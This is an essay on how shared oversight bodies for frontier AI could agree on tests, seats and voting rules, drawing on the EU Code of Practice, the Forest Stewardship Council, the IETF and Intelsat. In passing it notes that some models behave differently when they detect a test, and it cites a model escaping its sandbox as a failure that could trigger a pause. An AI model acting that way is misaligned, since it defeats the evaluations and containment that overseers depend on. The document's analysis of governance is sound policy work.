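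### One test, three reasons

In a concrete but hypothetical example, a shared body proposes testing every frontier model for biological weapons assistance before release. Testers ask volunteers with a little training in biology to plan the production of a dangerous pathogen. Half use the model and half use only a search engine. Experts then grade the plans without knowing which group produced them.

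The security official supports the test because a terrorist with a good enough AI assistant might no longer need a state laboratory. The civil rights group supports it because epidemics tend to hit poor communities hardest, and because frightened governments reach for surveillance and emergency powers. The developer wants some protection if somebody sues it, and a common test keeps its rivals from saving money by skipping theirs.

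They can adopt the test without discussing any of this. If the model gives the volunteers a large advantage, all three will want it held back. They may disagree about publication, since the official wants to keep the results secret and the campaigners want to see everything. An obvious compromise is for the body to publish the verdict and withhold the methods.

Now suppose that the model passes, and the volunteers who used it did no better than the others. The test only covered novices, however. The body's experts estimate that a skilled group might still use the model to carry out an attack, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 over the first year, and that the attack would kill 10 million people. They also expect the model to speed up drug development enough to save 50,000 lives in the same year. All three members accept these figures, which give an expected loss of

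10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000 lives.

The developer compares 1,000 lives with 50,000 and votes for release. This way of counting sets the limit on risk, the benefit-to-harm ratio *B*/*H*, at 50,000 to 10 million, or 1 in 200. The risk is one-fiftieth of that limit.

The official doesn't accept the trade, so she votes no. Her job is to prevent mass-casualty attacks, and she thinks no product, whatever good it does, should carry more than a 1-in-a-million risk of such an attack.

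The civil rights group wants to know who would get the drugs. If they went to well-insured patients in rich countries while an epidemic would kill people everywhere, the group would not consider a net saving of lives enough to justify release. It will vote for release only with conditions on access.

Each of them is still acting on the concern that led them to support the test. They agreed only as long as those concerns led them to the same action. Better evidence would bring the developer and the official back into agreement only if it moved the estimate below 1 in a million or above 1 in 200, limits that differ by a factor of 5,000.

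Sunstein would advise the members to look for a narrower question. They might let hospitals and vetted drug companies use the model under supervision for six months before anyone decides on a public release. The official could accept this because fewer people would have access. The campaigners could ask for places for public hospitals, and the developer would have some income. If the members had only a truce, the result would depend on who could wait longer, which would probably be the developer if no law restricted it.

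### Which decisions need shared values

The six-month compromise depends on the members being able to divide the decision into smaller steps and withdraw access if something goes wrong. Oversight decisions vary a lot in both respects. The table lists them from the easiest to settle without shared values to the hardest.

| Decision | What members can usually settle | What stays in dispute |
|---|---|---|
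| Incident reporting | Which events a developer must report, to whom and how quickly | How much to publish, and whether a report can lead to a penalty |
| Test protocols | How to run a test, record it and repeat it | Which harms deserve a test, and what counts as a pass |
| Acceptable risk | Cases where the risk is very high or very low | Cases in between |
| Open release of model weights | Tests before release | Whether freedom to study and adapt a model justifies a loss of control that nobody can reverse |
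| Pace of development | How to measure progress, and perhaps a pause after a specified failure | How much delay is worth accepting, and who should bear its cost |

Incident reporting is easy to agree on because almost everyone can use the reports, and members can amend a bad form the next month. Test protocols are almost as easy. Engineers with opposite politics can agree that a test should use the latest version of a model and that a second team should be able to repeat it. But their politics affect which harms they choose to test for, because an oversight body doesn't have the money to test for all of them.

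Once a developer has published a model's weights (its parameters), no oversight body can recall them, so a trial like the six-month one that rescued the medical model would be impossible. Members could still agree on a waiting period in which the developer offers the model only through its own servers. That would settle when to decide, and perhaps provide better evidence, but members who see open access as a protection against corporate power will still disagree with those who see it as useful to attackers.

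The pace of development is even harder to agree on because no default is neutral. Going ahead exposes people to risks they didn't choose. Slowing down means that some patients will die before a drug arrives, and it would also help whichever company or country was behind. Members might agree in advance to stop after a particular failure, such as a model escaping from its sandbox, but a general speed limit would require them to compare the interests of nearly everyone. They need a voting rule or a public authority for that decision, because there may be no narrower question on which they agree.

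### Why agreement on tests is weaker than it looks

The biological test was useful to the three members because they expected that all of them could interpret the result. That expectation is often too optimistic in frontier AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, there is "no settled science of frontier assessment", and the industry has no common standards for turning a test result into a change in how a company deploys its model.

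A model can pass a safety test and still occasionally give a dangerous answer. Suppose testers ask the model for a dangerous procedure in *n* independent attempts and it never gives a working one. If its true success rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for *q* of about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. With 300 attempts, the testers can rule out a success rate above 1%, and they would need about 30,000 to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000. The developer will call 300 clean attempts a pass, but the official can reply that the model might still succeed once in every hundred tries.

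Even 30,000 attempts would not measure the risk that the members care about, because the probability of an attack also depends on how many people try, what equipment they have and whether the police catch them. The dispute over release is about *p*, the probability of a disaster, and estimating *p* from the *q* that testers measure requires assumptions that each member can challenge. Another problem, which Rost raised, is that some models behave differently when they detect a test.

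So values affect the test itself. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence a scientist should demand before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad it would be to accept it wrongly. We need stronger evidence that a drug isn't poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. For the same reason, the official and the developer will want different pass marks. A stricter mark lets through fewer dangerous models but holds back more harmless ones, and the members can't use statistics to decide which mistake is worse.

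Tests also become less useful over time, as the Council on Foreign Relations article warns. Members have to argue again about what to measure with each new benchmark, and decide whether a model needs another test each time its developer changes it. In Star and Griesemer's terms, a boundary object has to stay recognizable to every group that uses it. A test certificate is a less stable boundary object than a museum specimen, because the company may have altered the model since it was tested.

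Testing is still useful because even crude tests can detect large effects. A model that plainly helps beginners build a weapon will probably fail any reasonable version of the test. Agreement is weakest near the threshold, where the members most need a test result to settle their decision.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union has tried something close to this on a large scale. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright, and those whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act left the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't must prove compliance some other way.

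Nearly a thousand participants joined the first drafting session in September 2024, including developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. They worked in four groups under thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs. The chairs published three drafts, took comments after each one and then wrote the final text. The participants did not vote on it. The chairs decided which comments to accept, and the Commission and the member states then judged whether the Code was adequate. (Some participants complained that companies had too much influence on the result.)

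Two of the main disputes were over copyright and which risks belonged in the Code. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess. By the third draft, the chairs had moved it to a list of risks that developers might consider, and civil society groups objected. Under the final Code, these developers must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code also requires them to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but leaves much of that judgement to them.

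The Code is most specific where members of a shared body would most easily agree. It sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents: two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It calls for state-of-the-art testing methods and, in most cases, independent external evaluators, but it doesn't fix a list of tests. Each developer defines, explains and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Code sets no limit on the industry's pace. This pattern fits the theory well, though the chairs may have had other reasons for leaving these matters open.

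More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by 1 August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Google signed even though it had warned publicly that the Act and the Code might slow down AI in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, complaining that the copyright rules went too far. Meta declined to sign any of it, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

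xAI's choice shows one advantage of writing an agreement in separate chapters. The company could commit itself on catastrophic risks, where it presumably had fewer objections, without conceding the argument over copyright. A single document might have lost it altogether.

The Code is weaker evidence of agreement between people with different values than the number of participants suggests. Only companies could sign it, so the campaigners who lost the argument over discrimination never had to say whether they accepted the result, and their silence isn't evidence either way. The companies faced a law with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for providers of general-purpose models, and some may have signed because it was the cheapest way to comply. That looks more like a modus vivendi than like Sunstein's agreement, and the two will be hard to tell apart until the law weakens. Still, the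 process produced detailed rules that most leading Western developers accepted, without anybody first settling what AI is for.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The companies behind the Dumfries House Principles began with values instead. King Charles III launched the ten principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026. LaCasse calls the companies signatories, but the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes them only as contributors and says that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". The principles are not binding in either case, and Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) calls them voluntary.

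Most of the principles are hard to oppose. They hold that AI is an essential engine of human progress and that prudence at the frontier is common sense. The Associated Press reports that they also call for AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and for humans to stay in control because the "stakes are ultimate". According to LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats*, another principle is that the benefits and burdens of AI should be shared fairly.

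If the hypothetical oversight body applied these principles to the medical model, each member could cite one of them without having to change its vote. The developer would cite progress, the official would cite prudence, and the civil rights group would cite fair sharing.

The same thing may have happened among the companies. Shortly before the King's first meeting with AI leaders in September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that frontier development should slow down, The National notes. At the meeting, Jensen Huang of Nvidia called for building AI safely, opening it to more people and raising ambitions, according to Infobae. The two men have quite different views on pace, but both their companies contributed to a text that recommends prudence, a principle few would have opposed.

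Agreement on abstractions can still be useful. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) considers agreement on abstract formulas, such as freedom of speech, crucial to making a constitution, and agreement on particular practices crucial to living under one. But a constitution comes with courts, which spend decades working out what freedom of speech means in particular cases. The Dumfries House Principles have no court or other body responsible for deciding whether a given release was prudent.

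Some of the principles are specific enough to develop further. One is that "developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to The National, and a legislature could write a liability rule on that basis. Infobae reports that the principles also include a call for international agreement on absolute limits for biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants G20 leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI in Manchester in November 2027. If the limits became a treaty that defined self-replication and appointed someone to check for it, the principles would have been a useful first draft. At the launch, John Lazar, who heads the Royal Academy of Engineering, similarly asked engineers to establish who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

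### Exclusion and postponed conflict

Some political theorists distrust consensus of any kind. Chantal Mouffe has argued that every consensus reflects the power relations of its time and leaves somebody out. When people treat a consensus as the reasonable view, those outside it look unreasonable, but the conflict remains.

AI oversight gives her argument some support. If a body acts only where all its members' concerns overlap, it will test for biological weapons, which everyone fears, and neglect harms that worry only some of them. Discrimination came off the EU's mandatory list in roughly this way. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that the public won't trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith, because members leave out whatever they don't all agree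 on.

Confidential drafting hides disagreement from people who might have shared the losing view. Infobae reports that the King told his guests he had heard of robust debate and some disagreement over the Dumfries House Principles, but the published announcement doesn't say who disagreed or about what.

Postponing a disagreement also has drawbacks. Stix and Maas point out that a group that rushes to agree on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led it to a better one. Members may also invest on the strength of the early agreement, which makes the postponed conflict harder to resolve. A developer that has spent billions on a model will fight harder over acceptable risk than it would have before training began.

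Sunstein replies that leaving deep questions open can be a form of respect. Nobody has to renounce a belief to take part, and a member can lose a decision without the group rejecting their principles. Postponing these questions also allows time to gather more evidence, and if the estimated risk falls far enough, the conflict may disappear. If members had to settle the questions first, there could easily be no rule at all, which in frontier AI usually means that the developer decides.

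This reply works for participants who can reopen the question, but it does little for people who don't take part or for members whose concerns never reach the agenda. A shared body could partly address the objection by publishing dissents, giving each agreement an expiry date and letting a minority of members require a test for a harm that the others consider minor. This last measure would cost developers some money and sometimes waste it, but it would have kept discrimination on the EU's list without requiring anyone to agree on how much it matters.

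## Who should sit on the body, and how should it vote?

A rule that lets a minority of members demand a test for discrimination is useful only if some members care about discrimination. So the founders of a shared body make a lasting choice when they decide, before anyone votes, which groups get seats and who may fill them.

### Four ways to fill a seat

Founders can reserve seats for interest groups, as the International Labour Organization does. Each member country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, and each delegate votes individually. The government nominates all four, but it is supposed to agree on the employer and worker delegates with the country's most representative business groups and unions. Unions that think the government has chosen a compliant union instead can complain to a committee. The committee can largely settle these complaints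 because union members can be counted. Similar disputes over who represents the people affected by frontier AI would be harder to settle, because nobody has a membership list of them.

A body can also choose people for what they know. If it doesn't want them to decide questions of value as well, it can take their advice without giving them a vote. The *Statutes* of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies timber, allow its board to appoint non-voting technical advisers.

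Public appointment gives members a link to an elected government. When the US Congress set up the satellite company COMSAT in 1962, it provided for a board of 15. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), six directors represented telecommunications carriers, six represented the general public, and the President appointed three. The "general public" here meant people who had bought COMSAT shares, so only the three presidential appointees had any connection to Americans who owned no shares.

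The last method is to draw names by lot. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which considered the country's abortion law in 2016 and 2017, had a judge as chair and 99 other members. A polling company recruited those members at random to match the electorate by age, sex, class and region. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, fills its leadership posts through a committee with ten voting members. The IETF draws these ten at random from volunteers who have recently taken part in its work, and allows no more than two from the same employer.

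If members are chosen by lot, a company can't cultivate them in advance because nobody knows who they will be. But people chosen this way begin with little technical knowledge and answer to nobody afterwards. They seem better suited to deciding how much risk the public should bear for a given benefit than to judging whether a sandbox is secure. A body could give the first question to a citizens' panel and the second to experts, as long as someone was responsible for combining their answers.

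### Missing groups and poor representatives

The groups most often missing are large ones whose members each have a small stake. A developer may gain or lose billions from a rule on model releases, so it will pay people to attend every meeting. A hospital patient who might suffer in a cyberattack has little reason to follow the agenda, and probably doesn't know that the body exists. Future generations can't attend at all, and people in poor countries also have to find money for travel. FSC tries to pay for members who can't afford to attend, with priority for those from poorer countries.

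Some organizations are left out because they don't fit a category. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, was not a frontier developer, a regulator or a campaign group. A body with chambers for developers, governments and civil society might well have put it with the developers, alongside OpenAI.

A group may have a seat on the body and still not be represented. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin separates several questions that people often confuse: whether a group authorized its representative, whether it can hold that person to account, whether the person resembles the group, and whether the person acts in its interest. A civil rights lawyer on an AI body might resemble the people she speaks for and work hard for them, even though they didn't choose her and couldn't remove her. A trade association's delegate might have its members' full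 authorization and still put the views of the three largest members ahead of the rest.

Groups also disagree among themselves. Some civil society organizations want developers to publish model weights so that outsiders can study them, and others want to stop anyone from doing so. One seat for "civil society" hides that argument, because whoever wins the seat casts the vote for both sides. Two seats are better if the founders know in advance where the division lies. (Representatives of the public may also drift toward the industry's view over time, which is a form of capture.)

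### The cost of losing votes and the cost of reaching a decision

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock ask how many members of a group should have to agree before it acts. They consider two costs:

- *E*(*k*), the cost that a member expects to bear when others outvote her, if a decision needs *k* votes out of *n*. It falls as *k* rises, and reaches zero at unanimity, since she can then block anything that would hurt her.
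- *D*(*k*), the cost of reaching a decision, mostly in time and bargaining. It rises with *k*, and rises steeply near unanimity because each of the last few members can hold out for a concession.

The best rule is the *k* that minimizes *E*(*k*) + *D*(*k*). Suppose, for example, that *E* = *a*(*n* − *k*)² and *D* = *bk*², where *a* measures how much being outvoted matters and *b* how much delay matters. These formulas are invented, and Buchanan and Tullock don't commit to any. The sum is smallest when *k* = *na*/(*a* + *b*). On a board of 12, the best requirement is 8 votes if being outvoted matters twice as much as delay, and 10 if it matters five times as much.

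The model gives no special status to a simple majority, and a body can use different thresholds for different decisions. A low threshold is enough for decisions about an incident form, but an irreversible step, such as publishing an AI system's weights, is a reason to require many more members to agree.

But the model understates the risks of unanimity. The political scientist Douglas Rae objected in 1975 that *E* falls to zero only if inaction can never harm members. If a factory owner vetoes every rule against pollution, someone who lives downwind goes on breathing the smoke, and a stricter voting rule makes this kind of harm worse. Rae had shown earlier that if a member does not know which side she will be on, and is equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal, simple majority gives her the best chance of getting the outcome she wants.

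George Tsebelis, another political scientist, calls those who can block a change veto players. In *Veto Players* (2002), he shows that adding veto players can make change harder but never easier, and that the effect depends on how far apart their preferences are. For example, three veto players might prefer rules at 2, 5 and 8 on a scale from 0 (developers face no rules) to 10 (they may release nothing). If each accepts only changes that move the rule closer to their own position, they can't agree to change a rule anywhere from 2 to 8, because a stricter rule is worse for the first and a looser one is worse for the third. If the current rule is at 1, all three will accept a move to 2.

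A fourth veto player who prefers 6 would change nothing, because the others already block everything she would block. If she prefers 10, rules between 8 and 10 become stuck as well. A shared body could therefore admit a third large American developer, whose preferences would probably be close to those of the first two, without making agreement much harder. Admitting a single organization of open-model developers might make it much harder. Unfortunately, adding the members a body most needs in order to be representative will often slow it down the most.

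### A board with 12 seats

Suppose a board has three chambers, for industry, government and civil society, with four seats each. Under a simple majority rule, a measure needs 7 of the 12 votes to pass. Under a concurrent majority rule, it needs a majority in every chamber, or 3 of the 4 votes in each.

Concurrent majority makes it much harder for industry to pass a measure than simple majority does, but much easier to block one. If all four industry members want a measure, they need 3 votes from outside their chamber under simple majority and 6 under concurrent majority. To block a measure, the four need 2 outside votes under simple majority, but under concurrent majority any 2 of them can block it, even if the other 10 board members are in favour.

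The table adds two rules for comparison. One is FSC's own rule for its 12-seat board, which requires 7 votes, including at least 2 from each chamber. The last two columns give the probability that a measure passes. In the first, each member independently approves with probability 0.7. In the second, industry members approve with probability 0.3 and everyone else with probability 0.9, so the average is still 0.7.

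| Rule | Outside votes a united industry chamber needs to pass a measure | Votes industry needs to block one | All members at 0.7 | Industry at 0.3, others at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (7 of 12) | 3 | 4 of its own and 2 outside | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| FSC board rule (7 of 12, with 2 per chamber) | 4 | 3 of its own | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Concurrent majority (3 of 4 in each chamber) | 6 | 2 of its own | 0.28 | 0.08 |
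| Unanimity | 8 | 1 of its own | 0.01 | 0.003 |

If each member independently votes in favour with probability 0.7, the probability that at least three of a chamber's four members do so is 4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 + 0.7⁴, or about 0.652. The probability that this happens in all three chambers is 0.652³, or about 0.28.

The last column is closer to what one would expect in AI, where developers will often oppose what the other two chambers want. This disagreement has little effect under simple majority, where a measure becomes slightly more likely to pass. Under concurrent majority, passing a measure was already difficult and becomes nearly impossible. FSC's rule for its board falls in between, and shows that a chamber can have some protection without giving half its members a veto.

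Real members don't vote independently, either. If each chamber always votes as a bloc, and each bloc approves with probability 0.7, a measure passes with probability 0.78 under simple majority and 0.34 under concurrent majority or unanimity, which both require all three blocs to approve. Deadlock would be less likely than in the table if members coordinated within their chambers, but each chamber would then bargain as a single member with a veto.

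### Who gains from deadlock

Who benefits when a measure fails depends on the default outcome, which these figures don't show. If a developer needs the board's approval to release a model, two civil society members can stop the release under concurrent majority, and a board that passes 28% of measures blocks 72% of releases. If developers may release models until the board votes for a restriction, two industry members can stop the restriction, and a veto is of little use to civil society. With the same pass rate, the board then allows 72% of the releases it votes on, even when each member has a 70% chance of wanting to stop them.

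The plans for the United States differ on what happens when the body deadlocks. Under Hassabis's proposal, deadlock would delay the developer once the tests became mandatory. Under the White House accord, the developer could release anyway. A campaign group offered a veto should ask what would happen to a release if it used the veto.

The default also affects what members will accept. In 1978, the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal described how an official who writes the only proposal on a ballot can exploit a bad default. Suppose the member with the deciding vote prefers 5 on the same scale of strictness. If the default is 0, she will accept anything up to 10, because even 9 is closer to 5 than 0 is. If the default is 4, she will accept only something between 4 and 6. Whoever drafts the proposal can therefore move the result much further from her preference when the default is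 0.

A failed vote could send the question to a public regulator or leave the model available to a few supervised users, rather than defaulting to release or prohibition. A small minority could also be allowed to halt a release for two weeks, after which the halt would lapse unless a majority confirmed it. The body could then respond quickly to a new danger, but members who wanted to keep a product off the market for longer would have to find more votes.

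### The Forest Stewardship Council

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) is probably the best-known organization that votes by chamber. Environmental groups, social organizations and companies founded it in 1993. It writes standards for responsible forestry. Independent certifiers inspect forests and suppliers, and companies that pass may sell wood and paper under the FSC label. Governments take almost no part in running it. State-controlled organizations can join only under special conditions and can't sit on the board.

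The *Statutes* of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), as amended through 2014, divide its members into economic, social and environmental chambers, each with a third of the votes. Each chamber splits its votes equally between members from the North (richer countries) and the South (poorer ones). Within each half, individual members together hold a tenth of the votes and organizations hold the rest. FSC still uses these weights.

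This arrangement limits the advantage of recruiting allies. Each of the six half-chambers has a sixth of the total vote, and its organizations hold nine tenths of that, or 15% of the total. If a half-chamber has 10 organizations, each holds 1.5%. If 90 more join, each holds 0.15%, and the half-chamber's share stays the same. A timber company that recruits allies can outnumber its rivals within the economic chamber, but it can't reduce the other two chambers' share of the vote.

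Some members, however, are hard to place in one of the three categories. Academics may belong in any chamber, depending on their main interest, and so may Indigenous organizations, depending on whether their orientation is commercial, social or environmental. The board decides doubtful cases. In 2025, more than thirty years after the founding, members were still voting on criteria for assigning new members to chambers.

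The general assembly meets about every three years. To pass in 2025, a motion needed participation by members holding more than half of each chamber's voting power, a majority in every chamber, and two thirds of the votes overall (FSC 2025). A motion with 55% support in every chamber would therefore fail because it lacked two thirds overall, and one with 80% overall would fail if a single chamber narrowly rejected it. The rules define consensus as the absence of sustained opposition, and count a vote that meets these thresholds as consensus.

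Something like the second case happened at the FSC in October 2022. According to Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*, a motion to make companies trace their wood won 74% of the total vote, but the economic chamber rejected it by 54% to 46%. A shift of less than 1.5% of the total voting power, in that chamber, would have passed it. Another motion would have stopped companies from advertising a type of FSC certificate unless they handled some certified wood. It won 69% of the total vote, but 74% of the economic chamber voted against it.

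Earthsight, a campaign group, considers all this a failure of the multi-stakeholder approach, but its figures are useful even to readers who disagree. It also counts the defeat of a motion to reform the culture of FSC's headquarters as a veto, though that motion had only 52% support overall and would have failed anyway. The social and environmental chambers blocked industry too. They voted down a motion, supported by 73% of the economic chamber, that would have let FSC expel members who denigrated it. Earthsight links that motion to a critical open letter it had organized the year before. If motions had needed only an overall majority, industry would have found it harder to protect itself from the first two, but FSC's critics would have had less protection from the expulsion motion.

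Members tried again in 2025, when they voted on 36 motions in Panama. FSC lists 16 that passed, including one for a "roadmap" toward a digital system for checking the volumes of certified wood. The economic chamber accepted the roadmap, which is much weaker than a duty to trace.

The Panama assembly also ended FSC's longest argument, over large areas of forest without roads or settlements. In 2014, members had passed a motion to protect these areas and left national groups to work out the details. If those groups failed to agree by the end of 2016, a default would apply. *FSC GA* (2025), from ATIBT, an association of tropical timber companies, reports that certified companies had to set aside 80% of any such forest in their concessions as a result, which in some cases meant more than half the concession. The default favored environmental groups, and the companies could not get enough votes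 to change it.

But the companies could leave or never join. Utrecht University's *Motion by Utrecht biologist Joeri Zwerts on logging in primary forests* quotes Zwerts, a member of the environmental chamber, as saying that the dispute had stalled FSC's growth for ten years and threatened its existence. He argued that governments had already marked these areas for logging, so if certified companies stayed out, others would go in. He spent six months talking to Indigenous peoples, trade unions, governments and the World Wide Fund for Nature. His motion, which allows logging under ecological limits with monitoring, passed by an overwhelming majority.

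So the default under FSC's rules differed from the default outside the organization. A voluntary AI body would have the same problem, because a deadlock over certification will mostly hurt the body as long as uncertified models are legal and sell well.

Rainforest Action Network (2025), a founding member, saw the same vote as the removal of critical protections and resigned on 18 December. It also objected that members had rejected closer oversight of the process by which two Indonesian forestry groups are meant to repair past harm before returning to FSC. Before the vote, Soeprihanto (2025), secretary-general of Indonesia's association of forest concession holders, had argued in *Motion 28 at FSC General Assembly risks stalling remedy progress* that new requirements would hinder a process that already worked.

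The forest group FERN left the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) before Rainforest Action Network did. Eco-Business' *Ahead of meeting, Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) loses another supporter* reports that FERN left over FSC's pursuit of carbon credits, shortly before the 2011 assembly. Greenpeace International, another founder, let its membership lapse in 2018. Eco-Business' *Greenpeace International ends its Forest Stewardship Council membership* says that it wanted more transparency and better checks on whether certified companies met the standards. The Sierra Club's *Forest Stewardship Council Certification* explains that the Sierra Club has stayed because it considers FSC "far from perfect" but the best system available, and believes members can improve it from within.

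When a strict environmental group leaves, the environmental chamber keeps its third of the votes and the remaining groups share them, so the chamber may become more willing to compromise. In 2022, FSC changed its rule on plantations to let companies certify land where they had cleared natural forest between 1994 and 2020. Rainforest Action Network campaigned against the change, but 90% of the environmental chamber voted for it. The majority may have had the better argument, since readmitted companies would have to compensate the communities they had harmed. But the balance of votes between chambers did not show how many environmental groups had already left.

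It is also hard to add a chamber later. Indigenous organizations have no chamber of their own in the international FSC, and in 2025 members considered creating one. FSC's *Amendments to Section 5.2 of the Rules of Procedure* (2025) exempted the motion from the ban on late motions. The motion appears to have failed, since it is neither among the passed motions that FSC names nor among the six that FSC's *Motions Outcomes* lists as never reaching a vote. Each of the three existing chambers had to agree, and a fourth would presumably have reduced each one's share of the votes from a third to a quarter. FSC's Canadian branch already has four chambers, including one for Aboriginal Peoples. Working Forest's *FSC Canada welcomes Lorraine Rekmans and Nature Quebec* lists Rekmans as a director for that chamber, while FSC places her in the social chamber on its international board. If the founders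 of an AI body leave out civil society, they should expect the same difficulty in adding it later.

The Utrecht account cites a study in *Nature* by Zwerts and colleagues, which found that FSC certification helped gorillas, elephants and other large mammals in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. This is decent evidence for certification in those two countries, but it doesn't show that another voting rule would have done worse.

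### Rough consensus

The IETF has no formal members, so it has no votes to count. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list and argue. To gauge opinion, the chair of a meeting may ask those in favour of a proposal to hum, and then those against. In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014), the engineer Pete Resnick explains that the chair then asks the objectors for their reasons, and the group has to address each one.

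The group must answer an objection, but it doesn't have to satisfy the objector. Suppose an engineer complains that a new message format wastes bandwidth. If the others find that the waste would make the format unusable on slow connections, they have to fix the format, even if he is the only one who complained. If they find that the waste is small and allows much simpler software, they can explain this and go ahead even if he still disagrees. The chair judges whether they have really answered his objection, and he can appeal the chair's decision.

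Recruiting extra people to take a side achieves little, because the decision depends on the reasons given rather than on how many people give them. Resnick imagines a proposal with five supporters and a hundred opponents, most of whom were asked to come and repeat an objection the group has already addressed. The chair could still find rough consensus in favour of the proposal.

This method would suit an AI body writing an incident form or a test protocol. A small university laboratory that noticed a flaw in a test could hold up three large developers, and the developers couldn't get past it by bringing more staff. But the method depends on objections that can be shown to be right or wrong. When the security official in the biological test refuses to accept more than a 1-in-a-million risk, no one can point to a mistake she has made. The others can say that they considered her view and preferred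 their own, which amounts to an uncounted majority vote in which the chair decides whose values prevail.

The IETF has run into a milder version of this problem. In 2013, a group working on video calls between browsers had to choose a video format that every browser would support. The candidates were H.264, which was widely used but could require patent fees, and VP8, which Google offered for free. The engineers understood the technical differences but couldn't agree because their employers had different interests. A year later they settled on requiring browsers to support both. That compromise was reasonable for video formats, but a developer can't both release a model's weights and withhold them.

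### Votes in proportion to investment

In 1964, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries set up Intelsat, an international organization to own and run a global satellite system. Members invested money, and their votes depended on their expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. As Forethought explains, the United States began with about 60% of the votes, and a cap on later members' votes kept its share above half.

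Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total, so the Americans could not pass them without some European support. On budgets, contracts, launches and certain other matters, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so if all three sided with the Americans, the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously, perhaps because everyone could predict how a vote would end.

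Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Each country would have votes in proportion to its equity. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The note is tentative, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong.

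The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and whether to release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or 6 of the 9. Any four founders could therefore block a major decision, however small their investments, and the United States could block one alone.

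The proposal backs up these votes with technical controls. The founders' leaders would all have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, which nobody could unlock without two thirds of the founders. These controls are meant to stop the United States from taking over. But if any founder could use the switches alone, continuing the project would in effect require unanimity, whatever the voting rule.

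Weighted votes can help bring in the members a body most needs. Intelsat needed the country with the rockets, and a frontier AI body won't oversee much if the leading country or company refuses to join. But if votes followed investment or computing power, the largest developer would have the most say over the rules for its own models, and people who bear the risk without owning anything would have none. Forethought's plan removes part of this problem by letting companies buy equity but giving votes only to countries, though it has no seat for civil society. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) instead proposes encouraging people around the world to buy shares in the companies that develop AGI, within a framework that governments set. That would spread ownership, but mainly to those with money to invest.

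The American majority at Intelsat was temporary. To get a quick agreement on favorable terms, the United States promised to renegotiate later. The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped its share of the votes at 40% and added an assembly in which each country had one vote. Forethought's draft treaty includes a similar provision, under which the first arrangements would be replaced by 2045 or five years after AGI arrives, whichever comes first. The United States agreed to renegotiate in the 1960s partly because it expected its lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought concedes that a country whose lead in AI was growing might refuse such a bargain. Such a country might also sign the treaty and then be strong enough to ignore the deadline when it came.

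## Where does the body get its authority?

If a country ignores a treaty deadline, the other parties may have no way to make it comply. A developer is easier to compel, because a country where it does business can order it to cooperate. But legislators can't test models themselves, so they delegate the work in stages. The legislature instructs a public agency, the agency recognizes a private body, the private body approves auditors, and an auditor examines the developer. Each stage moves the work toward people who understand AI and away from anyone voters can remove.

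### What can go wrong at each link

Whoever delegates a task usually knows less about it than the delegate does. The delegate can withhold information or do the job badly where nobody is looking.

Legislators often write vague laws because they don't know what to ask for, and the agency then decides what the law means. Politicians may also pressure the agency later. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were reporting informally to a White House office, although the center is supposed to be independent.

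The agency has to judge a private body's methods, but most people who could do this well work for such bodies or for developers. The agency may end up checking paperwork instead, such as staff qualifications and a conflict-of-interest policy. The private body has a similar problem with its auditors, since an auditor who skipped half the interviews can hand in much the same report as one who did them all.

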